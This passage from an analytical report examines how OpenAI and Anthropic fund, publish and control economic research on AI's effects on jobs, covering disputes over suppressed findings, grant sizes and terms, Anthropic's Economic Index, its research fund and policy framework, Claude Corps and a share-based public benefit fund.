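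OpenAI also pays for some training directly. In November 2026 it gave £1 million to the King's Trust, a British youth charity, to teach AI skills to as many as 25,000 young people, with priority for those who are neither working nor studying. If the charity reaches all of them, the donation comes to £40 per person, which might cover a short course but not retraining for a new career.

### The dispute over the company's economists

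In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. WIRED's report relied on four unnamed sources, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*.

Cunningham wrote a farewell message to colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarised it as describing a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Landymore goes further, saying that the team was turning away from real research and acting as a propaganda arm. The quoted phrase supports eWeek's reading better. Complaining of a tension does not necessarily mean that the research has stopped being real. Both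 accounts got the message second-hand, from WIRED's sources.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted a message on the company's internal Slack, which WIRED saw. Kwon wrote that his view on hard subjects was "not that we shouldn't talk about them". But he thought that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it is the leading company putting AI into the world, and not only a research institution. He said it should build solutions as well as publish on the problems.

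As a publication policy, that message would treat good and bad news differently. A finding that ChatGPT saves accountants an hour a day needs no solution, so it could be published at once, but a finding that it is putting junior accountants out of work might have to wait for a solution that OpenAI can't supply on its own, such as a change to unemployment insurance. The published record could therefore become too positive even if nobody censored anything. The message doesn't tell anyone to withhold a result, and wanting to fix a problem that your own product causes is reasonable.

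OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, in 2024, and that the team's work covers disruption as well as benefits. Both claims may well be true, but a team can grow and study more topics while still withholding its least welcome results.

An earlier departure gives the accusation some support. Until October 2024, Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In his public post *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he gave "more freedom to publish" as one of his reasons for leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding the team, which had included an economic research group. Chatterji now oversees the company's economic research. Brundage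 made his complaint under his own name, so it is better evidence than an unnamed source's, but it is less specific because it concerned publishing in general, not job losses in particular. In the same post, he called OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

It is therefore well established that Cunningham left, that Kwon wrote the message and that Brundage wanted more freedom. The claim that OpenAI avoids publishing on job losses comes from anonymous sources, whom outsiders can't question. Neither eWeek nor Landymore mentions a particular finding that the company withheld. It is fairly likely that economists at OpenAI felt some pressure, because several sources made the same complaint and a senior colleague had left with a similar one. The evidence that this pressure changed what OpenAI published is much weaker.

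### What the published work can show

The work OpenAI's economists have published is one test of the accusation. *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper co-written by OpenAI staff, estimated that about 19% of American workers could see at least half of their tasks affected by language models. The figure was not reassuring, though it measured exposure rather than job losses.

In September 2025 Chatterji's team published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. According to WIRED, as relayed by Landymore, the study presented ChatGPT as creating economic value by raising productivity. An economist who used to work with OpenAI told WIRED anonymously that the company was increasingly publishing work that flattered its own technology. METR's *Tom Cunningham* confirms that Cunningham, who next joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, co-wrote the study. The team's best-known product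 was therefore partly the work of someone who criticised the team, so it would be a mistake to treat it as mere advocacy. However, data on what people type into ChatGPT can't show whether any of their colleagues lost a job.

By December OpenAI had also published a report which found that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. The company presented this as a benefit, as it surely is for many users. But if each worker saves an hour of an eight-hour day, an employer with a fixed amount of work could conclude that seven people can now do the work of eight. A study of employment would have to find out whether employers respond by cutting staff or by taking on more work.

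None of these three publications reports harm to employment, but none was designed to detect it. In 2026 OpenAI launched a programme for outside economists but named the first group only in August. Its own publications cannot support the growing optimism of its chief executive, Sam Altman, though he may be right. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* (2026) reported that, the day before the Foundation pledged the $250 million, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about AI eliminating entry-level office jobs.

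How suspicious a reader should be of a research record with no bad news depends on how often AI really harms employment, which is the question the studies were meant to answer. Suppose that a team completes six studies of employment, each with an independent 30% chance of finding harm. A team that published everything would have a clean record about 12% of the time (0.7 to the sixth power), while a team that shelved all bad news would have one every time. A clean record would therefore be about eight times as likely from the second team. If each study had only a 5% chance of finding harm, the team that published everything would have a clean record 74% of the time, and the record would barely distinguish the two teams.

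The calculation also assumes that somebody did the studies. An economist who expects trouble over a paper on layoffs can choose another topic, leaving no shelved draft to leak. A published finding of harm wouldn't clear the company either, because it might have withheld a worse one. A list of planned studies, published before anyone knew the results, would help more because outsiders could check which ones never appeared.

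### The $2 million for research on AI's harms

The grants that critics called "grantwashing" were for research into AI and mental health, not jobs, but they raise the same problem for researchers outside the company. OpenAI's for-profit company offered them in *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) and received more than 1,000 applications before closing the programme in January 2026. Each project could request between $5,000 and $100,000, and the programme had enough money for only 20 grants of the maximum size.

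In *Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms*, Matias and Epps (2025) argued that sums of this size can do more harm than good. They put the median research grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health in 2024 at $642,918. They think underfunded studies will inevitably be inconclusive, and so help a company by making its product's harms seem scientifically unsettled.

A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If heavy chatbot use raised the share of teenagers who have a mental-health crisis in a given year from 2% to 3%, a study would need about 3,800 heavy users and 3,800 other teenagers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $50 per participant, that would cost about $380,000. With $100,000, the researchers could afford 1,000 in each group and would miss the increase about 70% of the time. The company could then truthfully say that a study it funded had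 found no significant effect.

"Inevitably" is still too strong. Researchers with a much smaller budget could write 500 messages from imaginary people in distress, send them to a chatbot and have clinicians grade the replies. Such a study could reveal a dangerous fault that the company would have to fix, though it wouldn't measure how many people come to harm.

Matias and Epps also describe a problem that a larger grant wouldn't solve. In their own research, families who blamed a technology company for a relative's death refused to talk to scientists who had taken that company's money. A scientist who accepts $5,000 might lose access to the people whose testimony matters most, and might have their integrity questioned if a court later asks them for expert evidence.

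The main argument for accepting the money is that the study may otherwise never take place, because a public agency is unlikely to offer the same sum quickly. The number of applications suggests that many capable people have projects but no funding. Matias and Epps object to how little the companies give and on what terms, but they still want them to pay, because they say society badly needs faster research on these products. They propose that AI companies commit 3–5% of their research budgets to truly independent safety science, on the model of the Human Genome Project, which set aside a similar share to study its own ethical and social effects.

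OpenAI's later grants have better stated terms. For a 2026 programme on teenagers, OpenAI (2026) judged applications partly on whether they would produce trustworthy findings "regardless of whether those findings are favorable" to AI companies, although a panel of its own experts and advisers chose the recipients. In November 2026 the company pledged a separate $2 million to a research network on AI and children. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* reported that the teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results. Researchers probably have good reason to accept such a grant if a signed contract includes those terms, their topic suits a small budget and they don't need to interview bereaved families. Researchers who want to estimate how many people chatbots harm would probably do better to wait for a larger grant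 from another funder.

### Staff, grantees and data

OpenAI can decide whether its employees' papers are published, and an employee who disagrees may have no option but to resign. It has less power over the university researchers it funds, who can usually publish without its permission, but it still chooses the topic, the size of the grant and whether to give another. Matias and Epps point out that a company can use both kinds of influence at once. In 2019 Meta gave $50,000 each to six outside scientists studying well-being on Instagram, while its leaders, according to a court ruling, pressed its internal researchers to amend their work to limit the company's legal liability.

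OpenAI's data gives it influence even over researchers who take none of its money. Matias and Epps consider its records of ChatGPT use more valuable to science than the grants, and OpenAI did not offer those records with its mental-health funding. An economist with a permanent job and a large public grant would still have to ask OpenAI which industries use ChatGPT most heavily and what for.

OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, a programme for outside economists, in June. It gives each selected project $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. The economists or their assistants must do the hands-on analysis themselves, which gives them more independence than receiving finished tables from OpenAI's staff. But OpenAI approves the data and has an internal process for "review, and dissemination".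 A review might only check that no user can be identified, but it could also delay an unwelcome paper. That risk depends largely on whether the agreement sets a deadline and limits what reviewers may object to.

The data access that the Exchange offers matters more than the money. A good economist could raise $25,000 elsewhere, but no other funder can supply ChatGPT's usage records, and a researcher who has built a career on them has a strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. That reason may be strongest for young researchers. OpenAI's listed visiting researchers include doctoral students from MIT, Berkeley and Harvard, who have yet to find their first permanent jobs.

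One of the company's 14 policy grants, to a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, avoids most of this problem. The team is building a tool to predict how households would respond to cash handouts. The Straits Times' *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* reported that the team gets $100,000, half of it in OpenAI credits, and takes its spending data from a South Korean budgeting app. OpenAI therefore couldn't take away the data if it declined to renew the grant. Economists who want to know whether ChatGPT is replacing clerks have no equivalent source. Payroll records can show who lost a job, but not what the employer was using ChatGPT for at the time.

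## Anthropic's funding of outside economic research

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published summary figures on how people use Claude, which economists can download. A few months later, it began offering outside economists grants of up to $50,000 each. A $200 million fund has since replaced these grants, and Anthropic plans to spend most of it on projects that cost $5 million or more.

### The small grants of 2025

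Anthropic launched its Economic Futures Program in June 2025, offering research grants, policy meetings and more data on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Grants ranged from $10,000 to $50,000 and came with $5,000 in Claude credits and advice on analysing the company's data. Both professors and doctoral students could apply, and recipients had six months to present their findings.

*Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic's economists planned to choose 20 to 50 projects. The cash would therefore total at most $2.5 million. Sarah Heck, who ran the company's policy programmes, told Albergotti that the effort should be as "politically agnostic" as possible.

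Anthropic also published a list of questions that it hoped researchers would study. Some, such as which industries were losing more jobs than they gained, could produce unwelcome answers. In several others, Anthropic took for granted that faster adoption is good, for example by asking how governments could remove barriers that keep small businesses from using AI. It did not ask when an employer would do better to wait. Applicants could propose their own topics, but a doctoral student who needs $30,000 has a reason to pick one from the list.

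Anthropic's page on these grants lists the terms but not the recipients, so readers can't tell from it how many of the funded studies were finished or whether the results favoured the company. Acknowledgements in published papers should identify some of the studies, but not any that researchers dropped after finding results unfavourable to the company, which matter most for judging whether the funding biased the findings.

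Anthropic held policy meetings with Georgetown University in Washington in September 2025 and with the London School of Economics (LSE) in London that November. It offered speakers a fee and their travel costs, and asked for ideas that governments or other organisations could adopt within 18 months. According to LSE, the London speakers included Anna Thomas of the Institute for the Future of Work and the Oxford economist Maximilian Kasy.

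Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) covers nine kinds of policy, most of which came from these meetings, from independent researchers or from the company's Economic Advisory Council. Some would cost Anthropic much more than others. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, points out that American businesses can write off the cost of an AI system at once but face limits on deducting the cost of training staff. Sharfuddin would remove those limits. A government could also correct the imbalance by ending the immediate write-off for AI, which would make automation more expensive, but the article doesn't discuss that option.

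Other proposals would take money directly from AI companies. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a scheme to help workers displaced by automation. It would start at about $700 million a year and could grow through a tax on the AI revenue of very highly valued companies. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood suggested studying taxes on tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies count to measure and bill usage of their models. Anthropic thought such taxes deserved serious study "even though they would directly impact Anthropic's revenue and profitability."

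In the same article, the company argued for faster permits for data centres and power lines, which would help it grow. It presented most of the nine ideas as other people's, but wrote that it had consistently advocated permit reform itself.

### Why the company moved to large trials

Anthropic committed $10 million to expanding the programme in autumn 2025. In June 2026 it announced a much larger successor, the Economic Futures Research Fund, and a separate fellowship programme. WTOP reported that few details of the fund were available that day. Most were released in a research agenda on 22 July.

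Anthropic said in the agenda that it made the change because it thinks it can have the most effect through large projects, and because it had found it hard to manage many small grants at once.

| | Research awards, 2025 | Research fund, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a grant | $10,000–50,000 | Mostly $5–30 million, none under $1 million |
| Who can apply | Economists, including doctoral students | Universities, research institutes and experienced nonprofits |
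| Typical work | Analysis of data | Randomised trials, large pilots and evaluations |
| Sharing of results | Within six months | At key milestones |

Some of the questions are expensive to study. A pilot that pays people $1,500 a month for three years costs $54,000 per participant in payments alone, more than the largest grant of 2025. A $30 million grant could cover about 500 people and leave $3 million for the research.

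Larger trials also help with an old problem in research on retraining. If a charity trains 200 laid-off clerks and more of them find work than in an untrained comparison group, some may have taken jobs that untrained applicants would otherwise have got. A small trial can't easily show whether total employment rose. Anthropic suggests a "fire drill", in which promising programmes expand rapidly to reach job seekers across a whole state. That could show whether total employment rises, although with only one state taking part, researchers would struggle to separate the programmes' effect from other changes there that year.

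The fund has five priorities:

- how firms bring AI into the workplace, including experiments that compare systems designed with workers against systems designed from the top down
- retraining, job placement and the early careers of people whose junior tasks AI absorbs
- income support for people who stay out of work for much longer than unemployment insurance assumes
- ways to give workers a stake in AI's profits, and taxes that could pay for them
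- public spending on work such as teaching and community health, including guaranteed jobs

The $200 million fund is a huge amount of money for labour economists, and would pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects at $5–30 million each. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The fund therefore equals about 26 hours of revenue, although the company made an operating loss that quarter.

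The move to large grants probably makes recipients more dependent on Anthropic. An economist with a permanent post can do without a second $50,000 grant, but a research institute that has hired 40 people for a $20 million trial may have to dismiss many of them if no new money follows. Few organisations can run trials on that scale, and governments deciding how to regulate AI at work are likely to want advice from the same ones. Anthropic is also interested in partners that could run a programme of many small pilots. If those partners were free to choose the pilots, they would make some of the decisions instead of the company.

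### Who chooses, and on what terms

Anthropic's in-house economists both publish and fund research, according to the team's web page, *Economics*, which lists the Economic Futures Program among the team's work. The fund's own page, *Economic Futures*, described the five priorities in late November 2026 but named no reviewers or recipients. It also did not mention the "first pilot program" that the company had promised to say more about in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The $200 million is therefore a pledge, and the fund's page does not show how much the company has awarded or paid.

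The July agenda doesn't cover whether researchers may publish without permission, whether Anthropic can review their drafts or whether they must pre-register their studies by publishing an analysis plan before seeing the data. It refers applicants to a separate request for proposals. Pre-registration would be especially valuable for the income pilots, which Anthropic wants to measure seven kinds of outcome, from consumption to child development. If a payment had no effect on any of them, and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one would look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95⁷). A researcher or funder who could choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the results could then present a chance finding as an effect of the payment.

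The agenda does favour openness in one way, by seeking researchers who are willing to share publicly what they are learning at key milestones, because early findings can be more useful than a late answer. This would make a bad result harder to hide, since outsiders would notice if the updates stopped. By contrast, OpenAI expects outside economists in its Economic Research Exchange to share intermediate findings with its own research team.

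Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt, has disclosed more about its awards than Anthropic has. Marine Technology News' *Schmidt Sciences Awards Over $3m to Study AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) lists the researchers who will lead the 19 funded studies, chosen from more than 300 applicants, and names the outside economists who helped select them, including Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson. Outsiders can therefore look for ties between judges and winners, and later count how many of the 19 studies led to a publication.

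An outside panel would not remove every tie between Anthropic and its fund's reviewers. Ioana Marinescu of the University of Pennsylvania, who helped select the Schmidt grants, was a member of Anthropic's advisory council in October 2025. Few leading economists work on AI so far, and AI companies want advice from many of them. But a published list of reviewers would at least let readers see such overlaps.

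### The Anthropic Economic Index

The Anthropic Economic Index measures how people use Claude. Software matches conversations to work tasks in the O*NET database and counts how often each kind of task appears. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) introduced the method, using millions of conversations. Anthropic also tracks whether people hand whole tasks to Claude or work through them with it, and by October 2025 it had found a shift towards handing over whole tasks.

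Some of the results would be hard to get from official statistics. When Anthropic extended the programme to Europe, it reported that Claude's most common use across Europe was coding, but that in Britain it was help with academic research, writing and educational material.

Outsiders can download the totals and redo calculations based on them. For good privacy reasons, they can't read the conversations, so they have to trust that Anthropic's software sorted them correctly. The company's leaders are also involved to some degree. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) thanked many people, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, for comments and other help. His contribution could have been anything from a passing remark to a close edit. Either way, it is slightly at odds with Daniela Amodei's assurance that the company runs its research teams separately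 from its business teams.

A more basic limitation is that the Index covers only one company's customers. If a bank moves its staff from ChatGPT to Claude, the Index will show more AI use in banking, even though the bank uses no more AI than before. Anthropic accepts that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story" and wants governments to collect their own data and set reporting requirements for AI companies, including Anthropic.

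This limitation affects the company's most reassuring finding from its data. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not had a significant effect on the American labour market (summarised in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). He used official figures to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers whose jobs contain few. Unemployment had not worsened in the first group relative to the second.

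Suppose that AI had raised unemployment by one percentage point among workers truly exposed to it, but that Claude usage data misclassified 30% of the workers in each group, perhaps because call centres mostly use other companies' models. Unemployment would then show a rise of 0.7 points in the "exposed" group and 0.3 in the "unexposed" group, so the measured effect would be 0.4 points instead of 1. Errors of this kind make any real effect look smaller. McCrory's finding is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but weaker evidence against a moderate one.

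Free, ready-to-use data also draws researchers towards the questions they can answer with it. The 2025 grants came with advice on using the Index. Anthropic has also given economists at the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute access to Claude, training and workshops on how Anthropic measures AI's economic effects. The announcement of that partnership mentions no cash. An economist with those resources can quickly find out which tasks accountants give to Claude, but not whether accounting firms then hired fewer trainees.

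There is at least one open-source alternative to Anthropic's index. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) discloses support from the US National Science Foundation and a gift from OpenAI. An economist who uses a different index may therefore still be relying on work funded by an AI company.

### Taxes, public stakes and the pace of AI

The fund is meant to test ideas from the Economic Policy Framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. The framework sorts policies by how severe unemployment becomes:

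| US unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax incentives for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance, payments to people who have used it up, measures to slow displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with possible new taxes and public stakes in AI |

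Several of these ideas could cost Anthropic a lot. They include taxes on AI use, measured by tokens, computing power or revenue, and the company wrote that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share." But it listed these taxes only for the worst case, for which it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies", alongside taxes on capital gains and general consumption, which would fall on many people and businesses outside the AI industry. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in the results when its fund pays researchers to compare these taxes. If a team found that customers would end up paying most of a token tax, the company could cite the study against the tax, though the finding might also be correct.

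Anthropic has proposed letting federal investment accounts for children, which can now hold only index funds, own stakes in AI companies. The change could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on who pays for the shares. If the companies had to donate the shares, their current owners would lose. If the accounts bought them, AI companies would gain millions of new investors with a reason to vote against anything that threatened AI profits. Anthropic was already moving towards selling its own shares to the public when it made the proposal.

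The framework goes further than the fund on the pace of AI. If unemployment reached about 10%, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that "manage the pace of displacement", as long as they applied to every company, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. This is a real concession, but it would come late. American unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, in a labour force of about 170 million, so some ten million more people would be out of work before the threshold was reached.

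The framework also draws on economic theory that implies governments should steer or stagger a disruptive technology's rollout when they can compensate the losers only imperfectly. None of the fund's five priorities is about testing that theory, though Anthropic does want to evaluate tax credits for firms that keep their staff, which might slow job losses without slowing AI. By contrast, Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) counts "brakes", measures that buy time, as one of four kinds of response.

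The fund could study the pace of adoption without changing its methods much, since it already wants experiments that randomly assign AI systems to firms or teams. If 200 call centres planned to adopt the same system, researchers could randomly choose half to wait 18 months. They could then compare how many workers in each group had lost their jobs, and how those who left had fared. Anthropic welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities, so a university could propose this now. The results might show that Anthropic's customers should buy its product later, so the company's response to such a proposal would reveal more about the fund's independence than its list of priorities does.

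### Whether predicting job losses helps Anthropic

Anthropic may also have a reason to exaggerate AI's harm to jobs, although people who worry about company-funded research usually expect such research to play down harm. A forecast that AI will soon do half of entry-level office work is also a claim about how good the product is. An employer who believes that Claude can do the work of an analyst on $80,000 a year might pay $20,000 for it, and an investor who expects employers to do so will pay more for Anthropic's shares.

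Albergotti reported that critics had accused Anthropic of using AI safety and regulation to consolidate power and raise its valuation. Those accusations were about safety, but the same reasoning applies to jobs. In June 2025 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, disputed the jobs forecast itself, saying OpenAI had seen no evidence of employers replacing entry-level jobs wholesale. Lightcap also had an interest, since OpenAI sells to the same employers and might prefer that their staff not be alarmed.

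Lichtenberg describes how Amodei's forecasts have changed. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later he was stressing that if AI automates 90% of a job, people may expand the remaining 10% and become far more productive. In June 2026, the month of the fund's launch, he suggested that lasting job loss might be intrinsic to the technology.

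McCrory published his much calmer essay in the same week as the fund's research agenda. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. If Anthropic employed economists mainly to advertise Claude as a replacement for workers, it would be strange to let the head of the team publish that forecast. One could reply that both messages are useful to the company, because investors hear that AI will replace workers while legislators hear that it hasn't yet. But if disagreement and agreement inside the company both count as evidence of a marketing strategy, the accusation can't be disproved.

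The two men's forecasts could also both be right if job losses come late and fast, because McCrory's runs to the summer of 2027 and Amodei's to 2030. McCrory acknowledges that hiring has weakened for young workers in the most exposed occupations, the group that most concerns Amodei. Still, the past gives some reason to doubt large forecasts. Anthropic's own economists point to a prominent study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad. A decade later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing healthily.

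Amodei replied to the charge by writing that he wasn't "trying to be a 'prophet of doom'" and wanted policymakers and businesses to have the best chance to adapt, according to WTOP. In the framework, Anthropic says it is not seeking job displacement and takes "no satisfaction" in contributing to it. Outsiders can't check these stated motives, but nothing in the company's published economic research contradicts them.

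Overstating AI's disruption could affect the research even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere. Most of what the fund wants to study is how to respond to disruption, so an economist who expects AI's effects to be modest, as Acemoglu did in a 2024 paper that the framework cites, will find less to apply for. A legislator who sees many trials of long-term income support might also conclude that economists expect mass unemployment, when the trials were run because a funder wanted to prepare for it. That error would probably do less harm than the opposite one, because much of the research would be useful anyway. For example, a good trial of longer unemployment benefits would help governments support laid-off steelworkers as well as paralegals whom Claude had replaced.

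## Anthropic's nonprofit fellowships and share-based fund

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Corps, which pays people early in their careers to spend a year helping nonprofits use the company's AI. In October it promised a Public Benefit Fund, funded with its own shares. The fellowships give nonprofits staff and a product but very little cash. The share fund could give away tens of billions of dollars, but Anthropic has kept control over whether, when and to whom the fund pays out.

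### What Claude Corps pays for

Anthropic has committed "an initial $150m" to train 1,000 fellows and place them full-time with at least 400 American nonprofits for 12 months. The hosts include a Texas food bank, a marine conservation group in Florida and a YMCA in North Carolina. CodePath, a nonprofit that teaches computer science to college students, employs the fellows and runs their training. Each fellow earns $85,000 plus benefits and spends five hours a week in training. Each host gets $10,000 and free Claude credits, as Gamboa reported in *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026).

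The programme therefore costs $150,000 per fellow:

| Item | Total | Share of $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries (1,000 × $85,000) | $85 million | 56.7% |
| Cash for hosts (400 × $10,000) | $4 million | 2.7% |
| Everything else | $61 million | 40.7% |

"Everything else" has to cover benefits, training, mentors, relocation and evaluation. It probably also includes the Claude credits, since Gamboa lists them as part of the commitment, so some of the $61 million may be Anthropic's own product at a price Anthropic sets. The hosts' share of cash would rise if more organisations took part, but only to 6.7% even if every fellow had a separate host. The NonProfit Times' *Anthropic Launches 'Claude Corps' With $150M Pledge* calls the $10,000 an "implementation grant", which suggests it is meant to help with the cost of taking part.

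The average host would get 2.5 fellows, which would cost Anthropic $375,000. Claude Corps doesn't let hosts choose to spend that money on something else. With $375,000 in unrestricted cash, a food bank could buy a refrigerated lorry and hire drivers, or hire a data analyst who prefers another company's software. At the average size of the OpenAI Foundation's first-round community grants, $150 million would have paid for about 770 unrestricted grants.

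Placing fellows in nonprofits still has a decent case behind it. According to The Next Web, most nonprofits lack the staff, money and technical knowledge to adopt AI tools that would help them. A small charity may struggle to recruit a good technologist even when it can afford one, and a fellow who spends about 35 hours a week on its problems is worth much more to it than a software licence.

Free software creates more reliance here, because the host also loses the person who set it up. If a fellow builds a system that uses Claude to forecast how much food each pantry will need, the food bank must maintain it alone after 12 months or rebuild it around something else. The system might not work with another model, but some of what the staff have learned would carry over, since a person who can spot a bad forecast from Claude can probably spot one from ChatGPT.

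Sceptics see the programme as a distribution strategy for Claude, according to The Next Web, but sales to the hosts alone would hardly justify the cost. If a host had 50 staff and later paid $25 a month per person for Claude, Anthropic would receive $15,000 a year and need 25 years to recover its $375,000. The company more plausibly gains from goodwill, which it had reason to want while preparing to go public, and from 1,000 trained users who keep using Claude at their next employers.

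As a worker transition programme, Claude Corps covers a narrow group. Anthropic wrote that AI companies have a responsibility to "invest directly in the workers absorbing the change", but fellows must have less than two years of full-time work experience, though they don't need a degree. The limit suits graduates who can't find a first job and excludes people such as a clerk laid off after ten years.

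### DeVaan's objection and the hosts' accounts

Bella DeVaan, who made the fox-and-henhouse remark when Anthropic launched Claude Corps, objected to more than the amount of money. DeVaan told Gamboa that AI companies can't be responsible for "their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is", because the public should determine it. DeVaan wants governments to regulate the companies more strictly and do their own research on AI's benefits and harms.

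The people involved in Claude Corps mostly said it would be useful. Daniela Amodei hoped that others, "public or private", would build on it. CodePath's chief executive, Michael Ellison, had long wanted to redesign AmeriCorps, the federal service programme, for an age of AI. The Trump administration cut AmeriCorps heavily in 2025. Ellison argued that nonprofits, governments and schools serve most Americans but tend to adopt technology late, so they need people who can help them adopt it. Jennifer Blatz, who runs StriveTogether, a network of groups in 27 states that help young people into better jobs, was delighted to be getting two fellows. Scott Burns of the Montgomery County Food Bank expected help with understanding donors and forecasting distribution, according to UK Fundraising's *Anthropic launches $150mn Claude Corps fellowship to place AI-trained workers* (2026).

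Even if all of this is true, it doesn't answer DeVaan, because a food bank can benefit from a fellow even if the public had no say in whether $150 million should go to AI fellowships. Ellison's comparison arguably helps DeVaan's case, because Congress sets the budget for AmeriCorps and voters can object to it, whereas Anthropic alone sets the budget for Claude Corps. Ellison and the hosts also spoke before any fellow had started work, and their organisations all stood to gain.

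Blatz's plans suggest that the programme could influence many more organisations than its 400 hosts. StriveTogether already uses AI to analyse some of its data, and Blatz hopes the fellows will help standardise its use across the network. If they standardise it around Claude, local groups that never applied to Anthropic may end up using Claude too. (Blatz was careful to add that AI is "a tool – not the whole strategy".)

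The programme has no results yet. The first 100 fellows were due to start in October 2026, so nobody can evaluate a full year of the programme until October 2027. UK Fundraising reported that the second cohort would start in January 2027, but Anthropic's current schedule lists March. The third is due to start in August 2027. If Anthropic keeps to that schedule, it will have placed all 1,000 fellows before the first 100 finish, and the evaluation will come too late to change much about how it spends the first $150 million. The evaluation could still affect whether the programme continues, which Amodei said would depend on a review after the first year.

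Anthropic plans to measure how far hosts advance their missions and how fellows' skills and careers develop. Its announcement does not describe a comparison group. Without one, a finding that 80% of former fellows had good jobs would show little, since people able to win a place might have found good jobs anyway. Choosing fellows by lottery from among qualified applicants would solve this. For the hosts, the most informative comparison would be with similar nonprofits that received the same value in cash, which might show that cash helps more.

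Social Finance, the nonprofit investment adviser in charge of the evaluation, also has a conflict of interest. Anthropic has asked it to build a longer-term financial vehicle that would let the programme grow. A favourable evaluation would make that vehicle more likely to go ahead, so a separate evaluator would be better.

### A fund made of Anthropic's own shares

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, with another 2% "at the board's discretion" for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. Public-benefit work that also has commercial value, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, will stay inside the company. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic gave the example of workers whose livelihoods AI destabilises, and thought they might need "bolder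 approaches" than its $200 million research fund.

The commitment required stockholder approval, which Anthropic seems to have obtained. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic issued 846,840,960 shares to the subsidiary, just under 5% of the total after the company's initial public offering (IPO). After the listing, UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reported that the fund had received its shares. However, Pollard's (2026) *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* still described the 5% as something Anthropic "plans to dedicate", and a report of the vote itself is hard to find.

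In October, Anthropic promised details of the fund's governance within months but had not disclosed the baseline, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. UA.News has since reported that the baseline is the IPO price of $83 a share. Anthropic does not seem to have published full rules for choosing recipients yet.

*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the fund had not yet given anything away. Anthropic had pledged the $200 million for research four months before it announced the fund, so that money should not be counted as new, although UA.News calls it the fund's first commitment.

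Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that the IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The table shows what a full 5% would be worth at that valuation and three others, if each 50% step builds on the last and the board adds the full 2% every time:

| Anthropic's value | Fund's stake | Fund's value |
|---|---|---|
| $0.75 trillion | 5% | $37.5 billion |
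| $1.5 trillion | 5% | $75 billion |
| $2.25 trillion | 7% | $157.5 billion |
| $3.375 trillion | 9% | about $304 billion |

(The fund's actual holding is a little smaller than 5% on this measure. About 847 million shares at $83 come to $70 billion.)

A 50% rise in the company's value would more than double the fund, to $157.5 billion. But $45 billion of that would be extra shares that the board could decline to add, and adding them would dilute every other stockholder. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders choose the other three through a special share, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Directors chosen by such people may be more willing than most directors to give away $45 billion of stock. The trustees have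 no power to choose the fund's grants, though.

### What a wholly owned LLC permits

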